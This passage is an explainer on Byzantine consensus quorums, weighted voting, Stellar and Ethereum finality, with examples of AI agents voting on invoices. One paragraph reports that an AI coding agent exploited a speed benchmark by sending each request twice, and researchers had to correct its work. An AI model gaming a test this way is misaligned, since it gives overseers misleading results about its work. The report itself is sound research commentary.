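The number of messages matters more for blockchains, which may have hundreds of nodes. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) reduces it by sending every vote through the leader, who combines n − f votes into one short signature and sends that to everybody. Nobody can produce the combined signature without n − f votes, so a faulty leader can withhold it but can't forge it. By the same count, a hundred nodes need about 800 messages per decision.

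HotStuff's saving over PBFT is greater when the leader changes. In PBFT, the new leader forwards reports from at least two thirds of the nodes to all the others, and each report can contain certificates made up of many signatures. The number of signatures therefore grows with the cube of n, the number of nodes. In HotStuff, the new leader forwards only the most recent certificate it knows of, so the number of signatures grows in proportion to n.

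The problem with this shortcut is that an honest node may hold a newer certificate that the leader has not seen, and may refuse to vote for anything that conflicts with it. HotStuff therefore adds a round of voting, which ensures that at least f + 1 honest nodes have a copy of a certificate before any node can bind itself to it. A new leader hears from n − f nodes, so at least one of them can supply the certificate. The extra round makes each decision slightly slower, but in Yin and colleagues' tests with more than a hundred nodes, HotStuff was about as fast as BFT-SMaRt, an established system based on PBFT.

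Message counts can exaggerate the benefit. *ChonkyBFT* (2025), which describes a protocol for the ZKsync blockchain, notes that the leader must still send and receive n messages, so the benefit may be negligible if the leader is the bottleneck. The count also doesn't reflect message size, and a proposed block can be several megabytes while a vote is tiny.

### Where 2f + 1 comes from

The number 2f + 1 follows from two demands on the size of a quorum, q.

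Any two quorums must share at least f + 1 nodes. At most f of those nodes are faulty, so at least one is honest and will not vote for two conflicting decisions. Two quorums contain 2q votes between them. There are only n nodes, so at least 2q − n nodes must have voted in both:

2q − n ≥ f + 1

The honest nodes must also be able to form a quorum without help, because all f faulty nodes may stay silent:

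q ≤ n − f

The first demand pushes q up and the second holds it down. Both can be met only if the largest quorum the second allows, n − f, is large enough for the first:

2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, and therefore n ≥ 3f + 1

This is the same bound as in the generals' problem. If n is exactly 3f + 1, the first requirement makes q at least 2f + 1 and the second makes it at most 2f + 1, so q must be 2f + 1. For any other n, the first requirement gives the smallest safe quorum as (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up.

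Malkhi and Reiter worked out this theory and gave the general formula in *Byzantine quorum systems* (1998). The formula applies to signed data, which a faulty node can withhold but can't alter undetected. Without signatures, a reader can't tell a real value from an invented one, and must look for a value that f + 1 nodes report. The overlap between any two quorums must then contain at least f + 1 honest nodes, so the quorums have to share at least 2f + 1 nodes, and the system needs more than 4f nodes.

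Malkhi and Reiter also allow for nodes that fail together. The designer lists the groups that might do so, such as machines that share software or an administrator. With signed data, safe quorums exist only if no three groups on the list together include every node. Suppose twelve agents run on three language models, four to each, and one flaw can corrupt every agent on a model. The three groups include all twelve agents, so no choice of quorums is safe. With four models and three agents on each, a quorum can consist of all the agents on any three models. Counting agents would miss this difference, because both systems have twelve, and twelve independent nodes can tolerate three faults.

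### When n is not 3f + 1

Castro and Liskov assume for simplicity that n is 3f + 1, but people who quote the quorum of 2f + 1 often leave out that assumption. The table shows what happens when a system of n nodes uses a quorum of 2f + 1 anyway, with f as large as n allows.

| Nodes (n) | Faults (f) | 2f + 1 | Fewest nodes two such quorums share | Shared nodes required (f + 1) | Smallest safe quorum |
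|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | **4** |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | **4** |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 87 | 28 | 57 | 27 | 29 | **58** |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 34 | 34 | 67 |

With five nodes and quorums of three, A, B and C could approve a payment while C, D and E reject it. If C is the traitor, no honest node has voted twice, yet the company has two valid and contradictory decisions. Quorums of four would prevent this, because any two of them share at least three nodes, at least two of which are honest. With six nodes, two quorums of three need not share any node, so the group can make contradictory decisions even if every node is honest. Three nodes might decide under one leader while the other three, cut off by a slow network, move to a new leader and decide the opposite.

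*Byzantine Fault Tolerant Consensus*, a set of instructions that developers can load into an AI agent, contains this mistake. It states that 87 agents can tolerate 28 compromised ones if decisions require 2f + 1 votes, which is 57. But the 59 honest agents could split into groups of 29 and 30, and the 28 compromised agents could vote with both, giving each side at least 57 votes. If decisions required 58 votes, the smaller side would fall one short.

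The sample code on the same page registers five voters and sets the quorum at three. If an agent outside the five makes a proposal, this setup is the unsafe five-node case. The code also counts a "yes" whenever a vote request reaches an agent, regardless of the agent's answer.

*Consensus Protocols Architecture*, the documentation for a package that coordinates AI agents, includes a function that calculates f from any number of agents and returns 2f + 1 as the quorum, with the comment "Minimum for safety". The page recommends this protocol for four to seven agents. The function returns a safe quorum for four or seven agents, but for five or six it returns three, when a safe quorum needs four.

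PBFT needs quorums to overlap because it has no trusted program to count the votes. If one program counted every vote and never approved conflicting proposals, any threshold would keep decisions consistent. But the group would then depend entirely on that program, and replication is meant to remove that kind of dependence.

Earlier versions of Istanbul BFT, a PBFT-style blockchain protocol, had both safety and liveness problems. Moniz (2020) gives a corrected description in *The Istanbul BFT Consensus Algorithm*. *Correctness Analysis of IBFT* (2019) proves that a modified version is safe when the quorum depends on the actual number of nodes. GoQuorum's *IBFT Consensus Overview* sets the quorum at two thirds of n, rounded up, which is the smallest safe quorum for every n when f is at its maximum. This means four nodes out of five, or 58 out of 87.

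Each node has one vote in all these calculations. If some votes count for more, the total weight of the overlap has to be large enough, however many nodes it contains.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Even specialists make mistakes in consensus protocols. Yin and colleagues describe PBFT-style leader changes as bug-prone and cite a safety violation found in Zyzzyva, a later protocol meant to be faster than PBFT. One response is to write the proof in a formal language and have a program called a proof assistant check every step. Bondarev, Ziborov and Yanovich (2026), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, survey more than 20 formally verified protocols, including PBFT, which has a safety proof in the proof assistant Rocq. Proofs of liveness are much less common because they depend on assumptions about timeouts and message delivery. Bondarev and colleagues also warn of a gap between the verified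 specifications and the software that people run.

AI has made such proofs much cheaper. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system in which an AI coding agent designs a consensus protocol, writes the software, tests it and proves it safe in the proof assistant Lean. Working from notes on 22 earlier papers, the agent produced a protocol named A-GREEMENT in about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $199. With five or nine nodes, its average response time was 12% shorter than the fastest existing protocol's when half the requests changed data, and 33% shorter when 5% did. A-GREEMENT tolerates crashes but not Byzantine faults.

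While building its library of proofs, the system also found four previously unreported flaws in two published protocols, which again handle only crashes. Two of the flaws, in EPaxos Revisited, let nodes execute conflicting commands in opposite orders, which caused the £5 difference between the two copies of a bank balance in the earlier example. The other two were in Bodega, and one of them let a client read a new value and then find no value on the next read.

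The other Bodega flaw was in how the software handled repeated requests. Suppose a client sets a value to 1 but never receives the reply. A second client sees the 1 and changes it to 2. When the first client tries again, its request carries a new identifier, so the nodes treat it as new and set the value back to 1. The result is wrong even though the nodes agree on the order of requests. PBFT prevents this by keeping the original timestamp on a repeated request.

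Burgelin and colleagues still had to correct the agent's work. They removed a flaw that A-GREEMENT had inherited from Bodega. The agent had also found a way to exploit the speed test, which simulated a separate random delay for each message. It sent each request twice over two connections and used whichever copy arrived first, which would be unlikely to help on a real network. The Lean proof covers only safety and applies to a model of the protocol, so a human expert had to check that the software matched the model.

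Researchers have begun to use AI in the same way for Byzantine protocols. In *Dugong* (2026), a development of about 125,000 lines of Lean, AI agents wrote most of the proofs, while people reviewed the definitions and theorem statements. This human review is essential because a theorem can be true but useless. For example, "no two decisions conflict" is true of any model in which no node ever decides. *Barnacle* (2026), which concerns protocols with several leaders at once, includes about 3,200 lines of concrete examples that test the definitions to guard against this problem, more than its roughly 2,000 lines of AI-generated proof.

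A company that wants to rely on such a protocol therefore doesn't need to follow the proof, but somebody has to check the definitions against the software. The definitions may cover crashes but not lies, or safety but not liveness. The model in *Dugong* leaves out the removal of duplicate transactions, which is closely related to the problem with Bodega's repeated requests. It also leaves out stake, the deposits that give some voters more weight than others in many blockchains. No proof about a protocol covers a mistake that all the honest nodes share. A proof for 3f + 1 nodes also does not apply to a program that uses a quorum of 2f + 1 with six agents.

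## Garg and Bridgman's weighted agreement: what changes when votes are unequal

PBFT gives every node one vote, but unequal votes predate it. Gifford's *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data* (1979) proposed them for files with copies on several servers. Each copy has a number of votes. A program must collect r votes to read the file and w votes to change it, and r + w must exceed the total number of votes. Every read then includes at least one copy that has the latest change, which the program can identify by its version number.

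In one of Gifford's examples, a server on the users' own network has two votes and two distant servers have one each. A read needs two votes (r = 2) and a change needs three (w = 3). Users can therefore read from the nearby server alone, which takes 75 milliseconds, but every change also needs a distant server. If each server is unavailable 1% of the time, reads fail about 0.02% of the time and changes fail about 1% of the time.

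Gifford's copies can be unreachable or out of date, but they never return fabricated data, so two groups of voters need only one copy in common. Garg and Bridgman's paper ends by suggesting a different use for weights. When some nodes are more likely to be right than others, giving them more weight should make the group's decision more likely to be right. These votes would help find the correct answer, whereas Gifford's only keep copies of a file consistent.

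### A limit on weight instead of numbers

In 2011, Vijay Garg and John Bridgman of the University of Texas at Austin studied Byzantine agreement with unequal votes. Bridgman's 2018 dissertation, *Reliable Distributed Information*, which Garg supervised, defines the problem. Each node has a weight that reflects what the designer knows about its reliability, and the weights add up to 1. Many nodes may be faulty, as long as their total weight is less than a third. The correct nodes must all reach the same decision in a finite number of rounds, and at least one of them must have proposed it.

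A designer who trusts only some of the nodes can divide all the weight among them and give the others none. Any number of the others can then fail without preventing agreement. If one node has all the weight, it decides alone.

Garg and Bridgman adapted two existing algorithms to weighted votes. Both need a known limit on message delays, as the generals' algorithm does, and neither uses signatures. In the one that tolerates any faulty weight below a third, the nodes vote "yes" or "no" and take turns as "king", starting with the heaviest. Each round has three steps:

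1. Every node sends its vote to all the others. A node keeps a value only if the votes for it make up at least two thirds of the total weight. Otherwise it becomes undecided.
2. The nodes exchange votes again. Each node adopts a value that has more than a third of the weight behind it, or stays undecided.
3. The king sends everyone its value. A node takes the king's value if it is undecided, or if its own value had less than two thirds of the weight in step 2.

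Suppose a node keeps its own value in step 3. At least two thirds of the weight supported that value, and less than a third can be faulty, so honest nodes with more than a third of the weight sent it to every node. An honest king therefore adopted the same value. After one round with an honest king, all the honest nodes agree, and they have enough weight to ignore any later faulty king.

The rounds continue until the nodes that have served as king have more total weight than the faulty nodes could have, so at least one king was honest. The second algorithm, which uses a "queen", takes two steps per round instead of three but tolerates only a faulty weight below a quarter of the total.

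### The quorum rule in weight

A PBFT-style protocol must handle late messages, so it needs a quorum rule. Let W be the total weight, F the largest faulty weight the system must survive, and q the weight of a quorum. The rule follows from the same two requirements as before.

Any two quorums share nodes with a total weight of at least 2q − W. This must be more than F, so that the shared nodes can't all be faulty:

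q > (W + F)/2

The honest nodes must also be able to form a quorum without the faulty ones:

q ≤ W − F

Both are possible only if (W + F)/2 is less than W − F, and therefore F < W/3.

In *Robust and Automated Reconfiguration of Byzantine Wide-Area Replication*, Chotkan, Nasrulin and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this rule in which F is the combined weight of the f heaviest nodes. A system that follows it can survive faults in any f nodes. If every weight is 1, the rule gives the usual quorum of (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up.

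Suppose a company has seven agents with weights 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The total is 13, and the faulty agents must weigh less than a third of that, so they may weigh up to 4. A quorum must weigh more than 8.5 and no more than 9, so it must weigh 9. The two heavy agents can form a quorum with any one light agent, and either heavy agent can form one with all five light agents.

| Faulty agents | Faulty weight | Within the limit? |
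|---|---|---|
| Four light | 4 | Yes |
| One heavy | 4 | Yes |
| One heavy and one light | 5 | No |
| Five light | 5 | No |
| Two heavy | 8 | No |

If four light agents fail, the other three still have a combined weight of 9 and can carry on. But if both heavy agents are compromised, they can approve an invoice with one light agent and reject it with another. Both decisions would have a weight of 9, even though every light agent followed the protocol.

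If the heavy weights increase slightly, the system can no longer tolerate even one faulty heavy agent. With weights 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the total is 15, and each heavy agent has exactly a third. If the quorum is 10, a compromised heavy agent can approve the invoice with the other heavy agent and reject it with the five light ones. If the quorum is 11, the same agent can block every decision by staying silent, because the other six agents have a combined weight of only 10.

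### Why weights can't raise the worst-case number

Seven agents with equal votes can tolerate any two faults. With weights of 4 and 1, the guaranteed number drops to one, because a heavy agent and a light agent together exceed the limit on faulty weight. Other weights might raise that number, but not above the two that equal votes guarantee.

The proof uses the heaviest third of the n agents, rounded up to ceiling(n/3). Their average weight is at least the average for the whole group, W/n, and there are at least n/3 of them, so together they weigh at least W/3. If they all fail, the faulty weight reaches the limit. Any weighting can therefore guarantee survival of at most ceiling(n/3) − 1 faults, which equals floor((n − 1)/3), the same limit as without weights.

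The generals' theorem leads to the same conclusion because it covers every protocol, including those that weight votes. The proof from weights also shows that the dangerous faults are those of the most trusted agents.

Weights change which combinations of faults a system can tolerate. Seven agents with equal votes can tolerate faults in any two agents, which makes 21 possible pairs. If two agents have weight 4 and five have weight 1, the system can tolerate only the 10 pairs in which both agents are light, but it can also tolerate faults in any three or four light agents. Whether this is better depends on which agents fail. The table shows the chance that the faults exceed the limit, assuming the agents fail independently.

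| Chance that each heavy agent is faulty | Chance that each light agent is faulty | Equal votes | Weights of 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 20% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 5.6% |

Weighting reduces the risk by more than three quarters if the company has judged its agents correctly. It multiplies the risk by about six if all the agents are equally reliable, and by about 25 if the company has trusted the wrong two.

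Bridgman compared several ways of weighting votes in a group of six nodes that each had a 10% chance of failing, plus a varying number of nodes that each had a 30% chance. The best method in that example made each node's weight inversely proportional to its chance of failure, so a reliable node had three times as many votes as an unreliable one. Adding the first few unreliable nodes increased the risk, and only adding many more began to reduce it.

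The inverse rule can also give reliable agents too much weight. For agents with failure chances of 1% and 20%, it would assign weights of 20 and 1. Either heavy agent could then break the system alone, and the risk would be 2.0%, compared with 1.4% for weights of 4 and 1. The rule also needs failure rates that a company is unlikely to know for agents it has just deployed.

Weights can also protect against particular groups of nodes that might fail together. In Bridgman's example, the designer of a six-node system worries that one group of three nodes, or any of four pairs, might do so. With equal votes, the system can survive only one faulty node. Bridgman found weights that give each of the five groups less than a third of the total, so the system can survive the failure of any one group. This fits Malkhi and Reiter's condition that no three such groups may together include every node, because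 three groups that each weigh less than a third can't add up to the whole.

### Gaining and losing weight

Garg and Bridgman also give a method for updating weights after each decision. A node suspects any other node that fails to send a required message or sends one in the wrong format. It also suspects a queen whose value contradicts one that had more than three quarters of the weight, because an honest queen would also have seen a majority for that value.

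The nodes first exchange their lists of suspects. In this version the faulty nodes hold less than a quarter of the total weight, so if accusers holding at least a quarter name the same suspect, at least one of them is honest. Every node adds such suspects to its own list. The nodes then run the agreement algorithm once per node to decide whether that node is faulty. They set the weight of each node they find faulty to zero and scale up the remaining weights proportionally so that they total 1 again.

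Bridgman proves that a correct node never loses weight in this way. A faulty node loses its weight if correct nodes holding at least a quarter of the total weight suspect it. But the method detects only violations of the protocol, so an agent that votes to pay a forged invoice keeps its full weight if it votes on time and in the right format.

The nodes can penalise wrong answers only if they find out which answers were wrong. Bridgman, Garg and Bharath Balasubramanian also studied this case. The nodes agree on what each of them proposed, add up the weights on each side and adopt the heavier one. They then learn whether the decision was right, for example because a company checks each invoice with the supplier after paying it. Nodes that proposed the wrong answer lose a fixed fraction of their weight.

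Garg and Bridgman simulated three rules. One never changed the weights, one penalised every wrong proposal, and one penalised wrong proposals only when the group's decision was also wrong. The first two each did well under one set of assumptions and badly under another, while the third did well under both. If at least one node makes no more than b mistakes, the number of wrong group decisions grows at most in proportion to b + log n, so the group learns to follow its most accurate member.

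Garg and Bridgman also worked out that, if the faulty weight is below a third of the total, the weighted majority is certain to be right when more than three quarters of the honest weight proposes the right answer. In the seven-agent example, suppose all four compromised agents are light and vote for a forged invoice. The honest agents hold 9 of the 13 votes and need 7 to reject it, so both heavy agents must recognise the forgery. If one of them is honestly mistaken, the forgery wins, even though the faulty weight is below a third. Later designs for language-model agents also learn weights from the agents' answers, so they face the same problem.

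### One table for everyone

All these rules assume that every node uses the same table of weights. Suppose one department runs agents A and B, another runs C and D, and each department trusts its own agents more.

| | A | B | C | D | Total | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table used by A and B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| Table used by C and D | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Each table is safe if every agent uses it, and tolerates faulty agents with a combined weight of up to 3. But A and B have 8 votes under their own table, enough to approve an invoice, while C and D have 8 votes under theirs, enough to reject it. The company then has two contradictory decisions, although no agent has lied or failed. An agent that privately adjusts its trust in the others can cause the same conflict without anyone noticing.

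Ripple, a payment network, had a version of this problem. Mazières writes in *The Stellar Consensus Protocol* that Ripple publishes a starter list of members that each participant can edit. The safety guarantee no longer holds if the lists differ too much, so participants are reluctant to edit theirs, and whoever maintains the starter list ends up with much of the power. A company that distributes one weight table to all its agents gives similar power to the table's author.

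### Stellar's quorum slices

Stellar, a payment network that has operated since 2015, lets each node choose which other nodes to trust. Each node names one or more "quorum slices". A slice is a set of nodes, including the node itself, whose agreement is enough to convince that node. A quorum is a set of nodes that contains at least one slice for each of its members.

A slice may therefore be smaller than a quorum. In one of Mazières's examples, node 1 has the slice {1, 2, 3}, while nodes 2, 3 and 4 all have the slice {2, 3, 4}. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 do not form a quorum, because the slice for nodes 2 and 3 includes node 4. The only quorum that includes node 1 is all four nodes.

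Another example has three tiers. Four well-known institutions at the top each require three of the four to agree, as in PBFT when it tolerates one fault. Each middle node requires any two of the top four, and each bottom node requires any two from the middle. Two bottom nodes may rely on entirely different middle nodes, but both depend indirectly on the same institutions at the top.

Slices can also express conditions that a single set of weights would handle badly. *Simplified SCP* (Mazières, Losa and Gafni, 2019) gives the example of a node that requires a majority of one company's nodes and a majority of another's, although the first company runs many more. In a simple weighted vote, the node would have to give less weight to each of the first company's nodes, and even then a large enough majority at one company could make up for a shortage at the other.

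Quorums must overlap even when nodes choose their own slices. If nodes 1, 2 and 3 trust only one another, and so do nodes 4, 5 and 6, each group is a quorum, and the two can reach contradictory decisions. Adding node 7 to every slice makes the groups overlap, but if node 7 is faulty, it can send the groups conflicting messages. Mazières therefore requires any two quorums to share a node even after the faulty nodes are deleted from the system and from every slice.

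Stellar guarantees agreement only between correct nodes that are "intertwined", meaning that every quorum containing one shares at least one correct node with every quorum containing the other. Losa, Gafni and Mazières show that the network may contain several separate clusters, each of which agrees internally and keeps working.

Nodes include their slices in every message, so a node can find out what the others require before it acts. A and B in the two departments would at least learn that C and D did not depend on them, but the protocol wouldn't make them change their choices. In *Fast and secure global payments with Stellar*, Lokhava, Losa and colleagues (2019) rely instead on what they call the "Internet hypothesis", that the nodes people care about will be intertwined in practice. They argue that financial institutions have a reason to stay in agreement because they want to trade with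 one another. Two departments with conflicting budgets may have no such reason.

Lokhava and colleagues also say that participants should, and do, choose large slices. Large slices make an outage more likely to stop payments, but they make it less likely that somebody will spend the same money twice, which is much worse than a delay.

### Changing the weights safely

Agents that share a table can still run into trouble when it changes. Suppose all four agents start with the first table and decide to move to the second. If C and D switch before A and B, the two pairs can make contradictory decisions in the meantime.

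The solution is to treat the change as a request in the same ordered list as the payments. If request 8 switches nodes to the second table from request 9, every correct node applies the old weights through request 8 and the new ones afterwards. A slow node may reach request 9 later than the others, but it will use the same table. Nodes must also keep the old table, because a certificate for request 7 is valid only under the old weights.

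Changing weights is at least as hard as reaching consensus. *How Hard is Asynchronous Weight Reassignment?* (2023) considers a system in which every server tries to change a weight at the same moment, and the rules allow only one change to take effect. The servers could use the successful change to settle any other question, for example by adopting the proposal of the server that made it. Fischer and colleagues' impossibility result therefore applies to changing weights too.

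Gifford had already dealt with the problem for files in 1979. A program that changes the votes must write the new rules to enough copies to form a write quorum under both the old rules and the new ones. Anyone still using the old rules then finds at least one copy with the new ones before completing a read. This works for servers that may be unavailable but never return false data.

Stellar lets a node change its slices at any time without permission. According to Lokhava and colleagues, this is at least as safe as a system in which every node permanently keeps all the slices it has ever used. The guarantee therefore depends on the old and new slices overlapping when taken together. This freedom helps when a dead member leaves the system stuck, because a node can stop relying on that member without waiting for a quorum. A closed group needs a quorum to remove the member, which is difficult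 if the member's absence is what prevents one.

### Weights for speed

Some systems use weights to reach decisions faster. WHEAT, a variant of a PBFT-style protocol, adds spare nodes and gives more weight to those with the best connections. *AWARE* (Berger, Reiser and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of five nodes that must survive one fault. With equal votes, a quorum needs four of the five. WHEAT gives the two best-connected nodes a weight of 2, which makes the total 7 and the quorum 5. Those two can then form a quorum with any third node, and if one of the two is slow or faulty, the other four nodes still can.

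Smaller, faster quorums require spare nodes. Thirteen nodes with equal votes can survive four faults. The same thirteen can instead be set up to survive three faults, which takes only ten nodes and leaves three as spares.

AWARE chooses the weights automatically. Each node times how long the others take to respond to it, so a faulty node can't improve its score by attaching false times to its messages. The nodes submit their measurements through the protocol's ordered list. They then all run the same calculation on the same data to find a faster set of weights, and adopt it together. If two nodes report different delays for the connection between them, AWARE uses the longer one.

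Putting the measurements in the shared list ensures that all nodes have the same numbers, but some numbers may still be false. Researchers already knew that two faulty nodes can understate the delay between them to look better connected. Chotkan and colleagues found that faulty nodes can also do damage by overstating their delays. In their simulations, each attack increased AWARE's decision time by about 9.5%. Their own system, Beware, limited the increase to about 3% by comparing the reports and discarding inconsistent ones.

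A faulty node can also report honestly until it has a large weight and then delay its messages. Chotkan and colleagues point out that the measurements alone can't reveal this, so Beware also learns from how fast the system actually ran with earlier sets of weights.

In WHEAT and AWARE, such attacks can only slow the system down. Their quorums tolerate faults in all f of the heaviest nodes, so correct nodes never contradict one another even if attackers obtain the largest weights. The seven agents with weights of 4 and 1 tolerate only one heavy fault. Two compromised agents that behaved well long enough to earn the heavy weights could get the same invoice both approved and rejected.

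## Ethereum: votes weighted by deposit

A company can list its own agents and decide how much weight each one gets. An open network has no such list, because anyone can join without permission. Giving every member one vote wouldn't work either, because one person could join a thousand times under different names.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named this problem and showed how hard it is to avoid. It distinguishes an entity, such as a person or a company, from an identity, such as a cryptographic key. Keys are very easy to make. Unless a trusted authority certifies that each identity belongs to a different entity, the only direct test is to give every identity a task that one entity could not do twice at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with ten times that member's computing power can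 pass as ten members. If the network tests identities at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each one and pass as any number of members. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much, because if three members can admit a newcomer, three attackers can admit as many false members as they like.

A system of 100 nodes can tolerate 33 faults, so three attackers with 11 false identities each can use up its entire tolerance.

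AI agents are about as easy to copy as keys. An operator can start another one with the same instructions and a new key, so a vote open to all agents would favour whoever started the most. The company whose four agents vote on invoices avoids this because it registers the agents itself, which makes it the trusted authority. A marketplace where strangers' agents vote would need some other way to stop operators from gaining influence by starting more agents.

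### Weight that costs money

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as payments, limits voting to validators, which are nodes that have deposited at least 32 units of the network's currency, ether (ETH). Each validator's vote counts in proportion to its deposit. Somebody with 640 ETH has the same total weight whether they run one validator or twenty, so creating extra identities gains them nothing.

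Voting weight is also expensive. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026) reports that validators held 43.8 million ETH at the end of September 2026, so a third of the weight would correspond to 14.6 million ETH. The deposit doesn't reveal who runs a validator, and one company may run many thousands of them, but the network can take ETH from the deposit if the validator breaks the rules.

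*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) introduced the voting rule. Blocks of transactions form a chain, which forks when two blocks follow the same parent. Validators vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals. Today's Ethereum has one checkpoint per epoch, a period of 6.4 minutes in which each validator votes once. In each vote, the validator names a source, which is a checkpoint that has already won a vote, and a target, which is a later checkpoint on the same branch.

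1. If validators with at least two thirds of the deposits vote for the same source and target, the target becomes "justified".
2. If the next checkpoint then becomes justified with the first one as its source, the first becomes final, and correct nodes never reverse it.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of such protocols, compares the two steps to prepare and commit in PBFT.

### Why two conflicting decisions expose a third of the deposits

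Validators must obey two rules. They must not cast two different votes for targets at the same height, meaning the same position in the sequence of checkpoints. They also must not cast a vote that surrounds another of their votes. For example, a vote from checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 8 surrounds a vote from 5 to 6.

Suppose two checkpoints on different branches both become final. If they are at the same height, each has votes from two thirds of the deposits. Those shares add up to four thirds, so validators with at least a third of the deposits voted for both and broke the first rule. This is the same overlap as in the weighted quorum formula.

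If the heights differ, say 5 on one branch and 9 on the other, the proof takes one more step. Checkpoint 5 is final, so two thirds of the deposits voted from 5 to 6. The other branch must have reached height 9 through a series of successful votes, each starting where the last one ended. If one of those votes landed on height 5 or 6, at least a third of the deposits voted twice for the same height. Otherwise, one vote must have skipped both heights, perhaps going from 4 to 8. That vote surrounds the vote from 5 to 6, and at least a third of the deposits must have cast both.

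Buterin and Griffith's rule has the same one-third limit as PBFT, but if attackers exceed it, their signatures identify them. Anybody can submit the two conflicting votes as evidence and collect a small reward. The network then "slashes" the offender, taking some or all of the deposit. The original design took the whole deposit, but Ethereum now takes a share that grows with the total weight slashed at around the same time. An operator who makes an isolated mistake therefore loses little, while offenders who together hold a third of the deposits lose everything.

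A penalty works only on validators who still have a deposit. Validators that once held two thirds of the deposits could withdraw their money and then sign a false version of the chain's history. Buterin and Griffith's design therefore holds each deposit for about four months after a validator leaves, and they expect users to check the chain every month or two so that they already know which checkpoints are final. When the membership changes, a vote needs two thirds of both the old set and the new one, much like Gifford's rule for changing the votes on a file. Otherwise two different sets of validators could each finalise a branch without anyone voting twice.

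Buterin and Griffith also prove that, whatever has happened before, two thirds of the validators can finalise a new checkpoint without breaking either rule, by building on the highest justified checkpoint. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) cites a version of both proofs checked in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

Slashing, like Garg and Bridgman's method for removing weight, punishes breaches of the protocol, not wrong answers, so a validator that votes once for an invalid block keeps its deposit. If AI agents had to pay deposits, their owners would provide the money, and a penalty would change an agent's behaviour only if its owner then fixed or replaced it.

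### When more than a third go silent

If validators with more than a third of the deposits stop voting, the rest can't reach two thirds, and nothing becomes final. In PBFT, the nodes would have to wait for the missing ones to return. Ethereum instead reduces the deposits of the silent validators until the active ones hold two thirds of what is left. Buterin and Griffith call this an inactivity leak.

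*Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (Pavloff, Amoussou-Guenou and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2024) calculates how long this takes. The leak starts after four epochs without a finalized checkpoint. Each validator has a score that rises by 4 for every epoch it misses, and in each epoch the validator loses its score times its deposit, divided by 2^26. As the score rises, the validator loses a larger share of its deposit each epoch. After t missed epochs, the deposit is e^(−t²/2^25) of its original size. Ethereum expels a validator when its deposit falls to 16.75 ETH, which takes 4,685 missed epochs from a start of 32 ETH.

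Suppose validators with 60% of the deposits are still voting. The other validators' deposits must shrink from 40% to 30% of the original total, because 60 is two thirds of 90. The table shows the formula's results for three cases.

| Share still voting | Time until checkpoints can become final again | Loss to each silent validator |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 7 days | 7% |
| 60% | 14 days | 25% |
| 50% | 21 days | 48%, then expulsion |

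The leak penalises validators that are cut off in the same way as dead ones. If a broken network splits honest validators into equal halves, each half appears silent on the other's branch, and its deposits there drain away. After about three weeks both branches have conflicting final checkpoints, although nobody has broken a rule. Attackers who hold 33% of the deposits and can reach both halves can cut this to about two days by voting on both branches at once, which is a slashable offence. If they alternate between the branches instead, the attack takes about two and a half days and they can't be slashed. Pavloff and colleagues think such attacks are unlikely in practice because the network would have to stay divided for so long.

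Three weeks is generous for a global network. A company that took weight away from agents after a few missed votes would make the same tradeoff between safety and liveness on a much shorter deadline, and an ordinary outage at a model provider might trigger the loss of weight.

### One faulty program

Several teams independently write validator software. If one program has a fault, every validator that runs it may fail at the same moment, so the relevant number is the share of total weight that depends on that program. In the table, all other validators are assumed to work correctly.

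| Weight that depends on the faulty program | The program stops voting | The program votes for an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a third | The others still have two thirds, so finality continues | The valid branch still becomes final |
| Between a third and two thirds | Finality stops | Neither branch becomes final |
| More than two thirds | Finality stops | The invalid block can become final |

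Ethereum has had failures in all three rows.

The mildest was on 4 December 2025 and affected Prysm, one of the programs that handle voting. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* traces it to nodes that had fallen behind and sent votes referring to a block from the previous epoch. To check such a vote, Prysm rebuilt an old copy of the chain's data, and some machines tried to do this more than 700 times at once. Nearly all Prysm nodes ran short of computing resources and answered their validators too late. Over 42 epochs, or about four and a half hours, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards. Finality continued because 75% of the weight was still voting at the worst point, about eight percentage points above the required two thirds. An attacker with a tenth of the deposits could have stopped finality at that point by staying silent.

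A similar fault had stopped finality in May 2023, when votes for old blocks overloaded both Prysm and another program, Teku. Prysm alone had about 33% of the network. Participation fell to 40% on 11 May and to 30.7% the next day, delaying finality by four epochs and then by nine. The second delay set off the main network's first inactivity leak, which cost validators an estimated 28 ETH. The chain recovered without intervention, partly because a third program, Lighthouse, discarded the votes for old blocks. Prysm's developers point out that discarding them would have been the worse choice if the chain had really forked. There is good reason to run both designs, because nobody could have known in advance which would suit the next emergency.

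After the 2025 failure, the Prysm team reported an estimate that Lighthouse might have more than 56% of the network. Flashbots' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* used a different measure and found that Lighthouse accounted for about 45% of the blocks it could classify in the second week of December. On either estimate, a Lighthouse fault like Prysm's would have stopped finality. If operators all leave a failed program for the same replacement, they can make the next failure more serious.

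### How 71% of the weight backed an invalid block

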